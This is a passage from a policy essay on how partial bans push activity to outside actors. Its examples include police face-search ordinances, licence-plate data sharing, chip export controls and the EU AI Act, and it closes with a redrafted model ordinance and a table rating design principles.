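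AI companies' recent calls for a slowdown are a test of the futility argument. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman echoed him. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the calls followed the resignation of a leading Anthropic researcher. If the resignation helped cause them, one person's refusal had an effect that the argument leaves out, but the only evidence for this is the order of events. The calls did not persuade China, which described them as a "Cold War tactic". Support for a slowdown seems to have spread more easily among American companies than to China.

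A partial rule can also make a wider one less likely. Voters may think a city ban has solved the problem, the false sense of security that Portland's drafters worried about. Legislators may also conclude that no ban can work if they see police openly evading one.

### Facts that would settle a particular case

Both sides could agree on most of the reasoning above and still disagree about a particular rule, because they expect different answers to these questions:

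| Question | Answer that favours the restriction | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the lost use could outsiders supply, and how soon? | A small part, or only after years | Nearly all of it, within weeks |
| Would outsiders do more because of the restriction? | No, they would do the same amount anyway | Yes, they would take over the work |
| Does each additional user add harm? | Yes | No, one user is enough to cause all of it |
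| Can anyone check what outsiders do? | They keep records and answer to courts | Their use leaves no trace |
| Will anyone use the delay? | Defenders are ready to act | Nobody has plans for the extra time |
| What does the restricted actor give up? | A few uses of little value | A lead or a service that protects people |
| How will others respond? | They copy the rule or agree to a wider one | They cite its failure as a reason to do nothing |

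Police records could answer some of these questions for Austin's face-search ban. An auditor could count Leander's searches before and after the ban, identify which ones came from Austin, and check how many led to a wrong name. An American pause in AI development would be much harder to judge, because researchers would have to estimate before it began how far Chinese progress relies on American models and whether a few extra months would make the next system safer.

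## Design principles that limit displacement

Lawmakers can limit displacement by covering more of the ways to reach a banned result, or by making the remaining ways less useful and easier to detect. Hardly anyone has measured how such provisions change the leakage rate. The evidence comes mostly from the history of illegal police searches in the United States and from a few recent state and city laws.

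### Cover the act, the request and the result

A ban on owning face-search software doesn't stop a detective from using somebody else's, but a rule can ban the search itself, whoever owns the software. Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) forbids public bodies to "obtain, retain, possess, access, request or use" a face-search system or information from one, with a few exceptions. The law binds state, county and municipal government, so police in one Maine town generally can't have police in the next run a search for them, as Austin's detectives did. It also forbids public bodies to make agreements to obtain searches from others, or to issue permits that allow others to run them.

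Even when police may not request a face search, someone may send them a match. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) proposed that staff in the Californian city destroy, without using, any match they hadn't requested. The City of Berkeley's published code is looser, since receiving evidence about a specific crime isn't a violation if nobody "intentionally solicited" it. Maine similarly lets officials use evidence from a face search that relates to a specific crime. Almost every match that police want relates to a specific crime, so these exceptions could allow much of what the laws otherwise prohibit. Under Berkeley's wording, police could send out a bulletin like San Francisco's and keep the name that came back, unless someone could prove they had wanted a face search.

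The ban in Bellingham, Washington, allows unrequested matches but requires an official to log each one, publish a report and, within 30 days, send a registered letter to everyone the match identified (City of Bellingham, 2021). The letter could warn a suspect during an investigation, so a better version of the rule would let a judge delay it.

A strict ban on using results has a bigger drawback, because detectives have to ignore the correct name of a murderer if the next town's police send it to them. Strict wording also needs enforcement, as Austin's experience showed.

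A rule can also cover work that contractors do for the restricted body. The rules in Maine and Bellingham cover searches that third parties run for the government, and the EU's AI Act does the same for police work. But contractors will charge more for the extra duties, and some small firms may not bid.

It can be hard to prove that someone was working for the police. In *State v. Mollica* (1989), FBI agents obtained a hotel guest's telephone records without a warrant, which federal law allowed but New Jersey's constitution did not. They gave the records to the state police. Logan (2013), in *Dirty Silver Platters*, explains that New Jersey's highest court would accept the records only if the federal agents had not been acting for the state. Planning an investigation together could make them the state's agents, but just exchanging information might not. Many displaced face searches happen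 through informal exchanges like this. A clause covering work done on another's behalf would catch hired firms but could miss favours, so the rule also needs to cover the results of searches.

### Rented chips, subsidiaries and chokepoints

When a rule covers only one of two routes to the same result, people can switch to the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its November 2026 chip rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would likewise put the different ways of getting location data under one warrant rule. In Washington State, according to the American Immigration Council, police already need a warrant to get licence-plate data from a private vendor, so they can't avoid the limits on their own cameras by buying a company's records.

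These provisions are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Routes that look equivalent may also carry different risks. For example, a data centre can cut off a customer who rents chips, but nobody can recall a chip after it reaches Shenzhen, so a regulator might reasonably put lighter conditions on renting.

A barred company may also buy through a subsidiary, which is why the November chip rule takes a customer's ultimate parent into account. BIS's broader Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed organizations to companies they own at least half of. The government suspended it after about six weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension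 to the truce between the two countries.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to test whether it worked. But its suspension suggests that extending restrictions to subsidiaries can affect so many companies at once that a government bargains the rule away. A listed company could also escape a 50% threshold by cutting its stake in a subsidiary to 49%.

Placing a control at a chokepoint that most routes to a capability pass through lets a regulator supervise a few organizations instead of thousands. Maine, for example, allows police to request facial recognition searches for serious crimes if they have probable cause. They must send in-state requests to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, and requests to other states or the FBI normally go through the State Police. Both agencies must log the requests, and the logs are public with the names of the people searched for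 removed.

A supplier can also be a chokepoint. Flock Safety, a plate-reader company, says in *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington* (2026) that it is adding safeguards to its platform throughout Washington to support compliance with the state's new law. A single software change can therefore affect every agency that uses the company's cameras.

The clearest evidence that a chokepoint can stop requests also comes from Washington. Sagrero Álvarez and Jimenez (2026) report in *Washington has blocked over 100,000 federal attempts to access license plate data* that immigrant advocates say drivers' data still gets out through other channels. The 100,000 may include several attempts by one agent to look up the same car. If each attempt was a separate search and agents got 30,000 of the answers elsewhere, the leakage rate would be 0.3, but nobody appears to have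 counted how many answers they got elsewhere.

### Removing the benefit of an outside search

Police often want evidence they can use in court, so excluding illegally obtained evidence removes much of the reason to collect it. The US Supreme Court adopted such a rule in 1914, but at first it applied only to federal officers. Under what lawyers called the "silver platter" doctrine, federal prosecutors could still use evidence that state police had found in an illegal search and handed over.

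The gap mattered most during Prohibition, when federal and state police both enforced the ban on alcohol. Federal prosecutors relied on state police partly because there were few federal agents but also, Logan finds, to avoid the exclusion rule. Thomas Dewey, a former federal prosecutor, said he had relied on evidence from New York's "unhampered police" in dozens of cases. One court described a "little school" in which federal officials taught local officers how to gather evidence for federal cases.

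In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that evidence from joint operations was inadmissible too. Judges then had to decide how much federal officers had taken part in each search, and they disagreed about how much participation made the evidence inadmissible. That question mattered much less after *Elkins v. United States* (1960), which barred evidence from unconstitutional state searches in federal trials even if no federal officer had been involved. A year later the Court extended the exclusion rule to state trials.

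This history suggests that a ban on using results is easier to apply than a ban on collusion, because a judge doesn't have to work out what officers agreed or understood. But the evidence consists of court cases and officials' statements, so it can't show how many searches moved to state police or moved back.

The Court closed the gap only for searches that violate the federal Constitution. Where one government has a stricter rule, Logan finds that courts usually still accept evidence from officers whom the rule doesn't bind. A state can write a broader exclusion, as Maine did when it barred illegal face matches from any proceeding before a public body, including administrative hearings. But a state law can't normally keep evidence out of federal court.

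Excluding a match from evidence does little if police only want to find someone, because the match may never appear in court. Exclusion can also let a guilty person go free. Defendants can challenge a match only if they know about it, so exclusion works best alongside a duty to tell them.

Private lawsuits can help people who are never charged with a crime. Maine lets them seek a court order over an illegal match, but its face-search law doesn't itself offer damages. Oregon's plate-reader law allows suits against suppliers, but Ky Fireside, who served on a state working group on plate readers, thinks relying on such suits puts a heavy burden on individuals. According to Nanguneri, Fireside said a resident would need "very powerful lawyers" who would agree to be paid only if they won. Fixed damages and payment of the winner's legal fees would make more suits practical, but might encourage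 claims over harmless errors.

### Defaults, logs and outside audits

Some police camera access is shared only because nobody has switched sharing off. News From The States reports that after researchers found federal agents could search police cameras in Washington state, the head of the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs blamed permissions that local police hadn't known about. If that explanation is right, keeping sharing off by default, as Washington now requires, should prevent most such accidents. But a default won't stop a police chief who wants to share, so the law also needs to limit who may receive access. Both measures can slow officers following a stolen car across a state line.

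Oregon lets police from other states get its plate data for a particular purpose, but does not give them unlimited or continuing access. The agency that shares the data must log who asked and how many cameras the search covered. This should make favours easier to detect than under Washington's law, if officers fill in the log honestly.

Access logs can help show how a surveillance system is used when officials won't say. Houlton, Maine, installed cameras capable of face recognition but wouldn't say whether staff had used that feature. The County's *Documents reveal how Houlton has used its controversial surveillance system* (2025) describes a year of access logs that the *Bangor Daily News* obtained through a records request. The logs listed 5,266 searches of "profiles". A local IT business owner said every one was face recognition, but the logs don't confirm this. They also can't always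 show who searched, because staff outside the police had given out more than 30 passwords and unidentified people used the system at least twice.

A public complaint seems to have prompted Houlton to change its practice. The town disconnected the cameras in February 2025, soon after a resident accused councillors of breaking the state's face-search law, and banned facial surveillance in June. The newspaper didn't report on the logs until August, so they didn't cause the change, but they provided evidence about what had happened.

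Public access to records also has drawbacks. The Association of Washington Cities (AWC) reports in *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026) that Washington's cities were receiving many requests for plate data, which were costly to answer and raised security concerns. The new law exempts the plate data, but not the audit trails, from disclosure (AWC, 2026). A journalist can therefore check how police use the plate readers without learning where every driver went.

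An audit needs to cover everyone who searches a town's data. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits and a system for detecting unusual searches. But these checks don't reach the outside agencies that search the town's cameras, according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against plate readers.

Auditors can check a random sample of log entries instead of reading them all. If 1% of searches are improper, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. However, the auditor must be able to recognize an improper search, which is difficult if the only reason logged is "investigation".

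### Wider agreements and a date for review

A government can extend a rule to outsiders by agreement, or by putting conditions on something they want. The EU's carbon border charge uses the second method for imported goods. Yew and colleagues point to a similar approach in the AI Act, which says it should cover foreign developers if their systems' output is intended for use in the EU. A city could also share license plate data only with police forces that accept its limits on using the data and passing it on.

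Such conditions work only if outsiders need what the government offers. The EU can set terms for companies that want European customers, but a small town may need its neighbours' help more than they need its licence plate data.

Very broad rules can also provoke enough opposition to defeat them. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster reports that companies and American allies protested. In May a new administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

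Lawmakers also need to know how much displacement occurs. Maryland requires three state agencies to count each year's federal requests for face searches, photographs and personal information for immigration enforcement. The count must include requests made through local police, which an ordinary count would be most likely to miss.

Maryland Department of Public Safety and Correctional Services' *Facial Recognition Federal Immigration Enforcement Requests* (2025) answers zero to every question for 2024. But when asked how many requests it had received, the department answered that federal agencies had completed no searches, which would leave out any request it refused. A reporting law therefore needs someone outside the agency to check that the answers match the questions.

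Counting uses should begin before a rule takes effect, because it is hard to estimate afterwards how many the rule removed. Paz also suggests simulating people's responses before adopting a rule, then revising the rule as evidence arrives. A simulation depends on guesses about behaviour, so it may be better at finding possible routes of displacement than at predicting a leakage rate.

The law can also set the number of outside searches that triggers a review. Suppose a face-search ban prevents 100 city searches a year, and an outside search does twice as much harm as a city search. The ban stops reducing harm when there are 50 outside searches a year. If auditors think they detect about half of outside searches, the city council should review the ban when the recorded number reaches 25 in a year.

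A fixed expiry date is harder to manipulate than a count. The expiry dates of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act made Congress debate surveillance reforms, but frequent deadlines make it harder for agencies and companies to plan.

### Testing a draft for escapes

Lawmakers can look for ways around a rule before they pass it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew and colleagues sort lawful ways around the EU's AI Act into three tiers, which also work as a test for other drafts:

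| Tier | Earlier example | Possible escape from the AI Act | Question for the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals | Run an AI system abroad and have a person there turn its output into a decision for the EU | Can someone get the same result in a way the definition leaves out? |
| Exemptions | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Describe commercial development as research | Who checks that an exemption is genuine? |
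| Categories | Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax, then removed its rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules | Describe a system for schools as a general-purpose model | Can someone change the category without reducing the harm? |

Numerical thresholds give developers another way to change a model's category. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer could train a large model, use its outputs to train a smaller one below the threshold, and sell the smaller one. The developer could also publish only the results of tests on which its model does badly.

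Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that a system still counts as AI if a firm adds a human reviewer or simple software to it. They also want technical standards to define open-source AI. Because firms often assess the risk of their own systems, they suggest using independent assessors instead. Their taxonomy mainly covers what a regulated firm could do to its own products and operations. A drafter worried about displacement also has to list who else could do what the rule bans, and ask what each could lawfully supply.

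### A narrow face-search ban, redrafted

Suppose a city's ordinance says only: "No city department may buy, own or operate face-recognition software." Its police could still use five routes:

- A neighbouring force runs a search and emails back the name.
- A vendor runs the search and sells the city a report, without selling it any software.
- A camera owner runs live face recognition and alerts officers to wanted people.
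- A contractor hired to find witnesses uses its own software.
- A federal agency runs a search for the city's detectives.

None of these clearly breaks the ordinance, because the city doesn't buy, own or operate the software. The contractor is the most doubtful case, since a court might treat its work as the city's. A redraft could say:

1. A "face search" is any automated attempt to identify or follow a person by their face or body.
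2. No city employee, and nobody working on the city's behalf, may run a face search or ask anyone else to run one.
3. City employees may not use the result of a face search to identify, find, stop or arrest anyone. If an outsider sends a name without explaining it, they must ask where it came from before using it.
4. The city may not sign a contract, issue a permit or share data so that someone else can run face searches.
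5. City officers remain bound by these rules when they work on joint task forces.
6. Police must log every face-search result they receive, with the sender and case number. They must notify the person identified within 30 days unless a judge allows a delay.
7. If someone's life is in immediate danger, a senior officer may approve a search or the use of a result in writing. An outside auditor reviews every approval and a sample of other cases.
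8. Anyone harmed by a violation may sue for a fixed sum and legal fees.
9. The council reviews the ordinance after two years, or sooner if police log 25 outside results in a year.

| Route | Under the redraft | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring force | Police may not ask for a search or use the result | The neighbour lies about where a name came from |
| Vendor | Police may not order a search or use the report | The vendor hides a face search inside a broader report |
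| Camera owner | Police may not ask for alerts or act on them | The owner searches for their own purposes |
| Contractor | The contractor may not run a search for the city | The contractor searches secretly and reports only an address |
| Federal agency | City police may not ask for a search or use the result | Federal agents run the search and make the arrest themselves |

The redraft makes the request or the use of the result a violation in all five cases. Most of the remaining ways around the rule require somebody to lie or to act without the city's police. An officer might also use a forbidden match to find a suspect, then collect other evidence and claim the case began with that. An auditor could check for this by looking at when the suspect's name first appeared in the file and what evidence the police had by then.

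The three tiers expose more weak points. Police might describe ordinary robberies as threats to life to use the exemption, so the auditor reviews every approval. They might also call a match a "lead", but clause 3 covers any use of the result. The broad definition in clause 1 stops police from switching to software that recognizes people by how they walk, but it could also cover harmless tools that only follow a moving figure on one camera.

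A city can't close every gap by itself. It generally can't change the rules of evidence in state courts, so excluding illegal matches would require a state law. It also can't forbid federal agents to run searches. It could refuse to lend officers to a task force that won't accept clause 5, but it might then lose federal help with serious crimes.

### What wider coverage costs

Broad wording can catch uses that nobody meant to restrict. Maine's law binds only public bodies, yet it needs exceptions for unlocking phones and scanning irises in jails. A ban that also covered private individuals could stop a blind person from using software that recognizes friends. Compliance can also be expensive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which a large company can afford more easily than a new rival.

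Rules on private camera owners may also conflict with free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, treating it as a restriction on speech. A law that barred a shopkeeper from sending police a video or a face match might face a similar challenge. Barring the police from using the match largely avoids the problem, because it restricts the government instead of the shopkeeper.

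Chokepoints give a great deal of power to whoever controls them. Flock can expose data from many cities at once by misconfiguring a setting. A state agency that blocks federal searches today could allow them all after an election. Public logs and separate approval for major changes would reduce these risks, but they would also slow urgent repairs.

A strong control also gives people more reason to find substitutes. According to Morrison Foerster, the November chip rule applies to American AI chips inside foreign-made products, however small the chips' share of the product. This gives a foreign server maker with Chinese customers a reason to use other chips, much as a European manufacturer once built satellites without American parts. If too many buyers switch, American chips will no longer be a chokepoint.

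Every additional duty also needs someone to enforce it. If an auditor spends 20 minutes on each of 300 searches, one sample takes 100 hours, and quarterly samples take 400 hours a year. A small city may not have the staff for that. It should probably start with the ban on using results, which covers all five routes in the example, and with turning sharing off by default, which needs little staff time. A national government controlling chips has better reason to start with the chokepoints, because a few manufacturers supply almost everyone.

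### Principles and routes

In the table, "closes" means anyone using the route would break the rule, "narrows" means some lawful use would remain, and "reveals" means the measure makes use of the route easier to detect. The ratings assume careful drafting, and they are judgements because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Principle | Other police and agencies | Vendors and brokers | Camera owners | Contractors | Smuggled or rented chips | Rival companies and countries |
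|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the banned act | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Cover requests and results | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes | – | – |
| Follow work done for others | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Closes | – | – |
| Treat equivalent routes alike | – | Closes | Narrows | – | Narrows | – |
| Look through to the parent company | – | – | – | – | Narrows | – |
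| Place controls at chokepoints | Narrows | Narrows | – | – | Narrows | Narrows |
| Remove the benefit | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | – | – |
| Keep sharing off by default | Narrows | – | – | – | – | – |
| Require logs and outside audits | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | – |
| Use agreements or trade conditions | Narrows | – | – | – | Narrows | Narrows |
| Measure displacement and review | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
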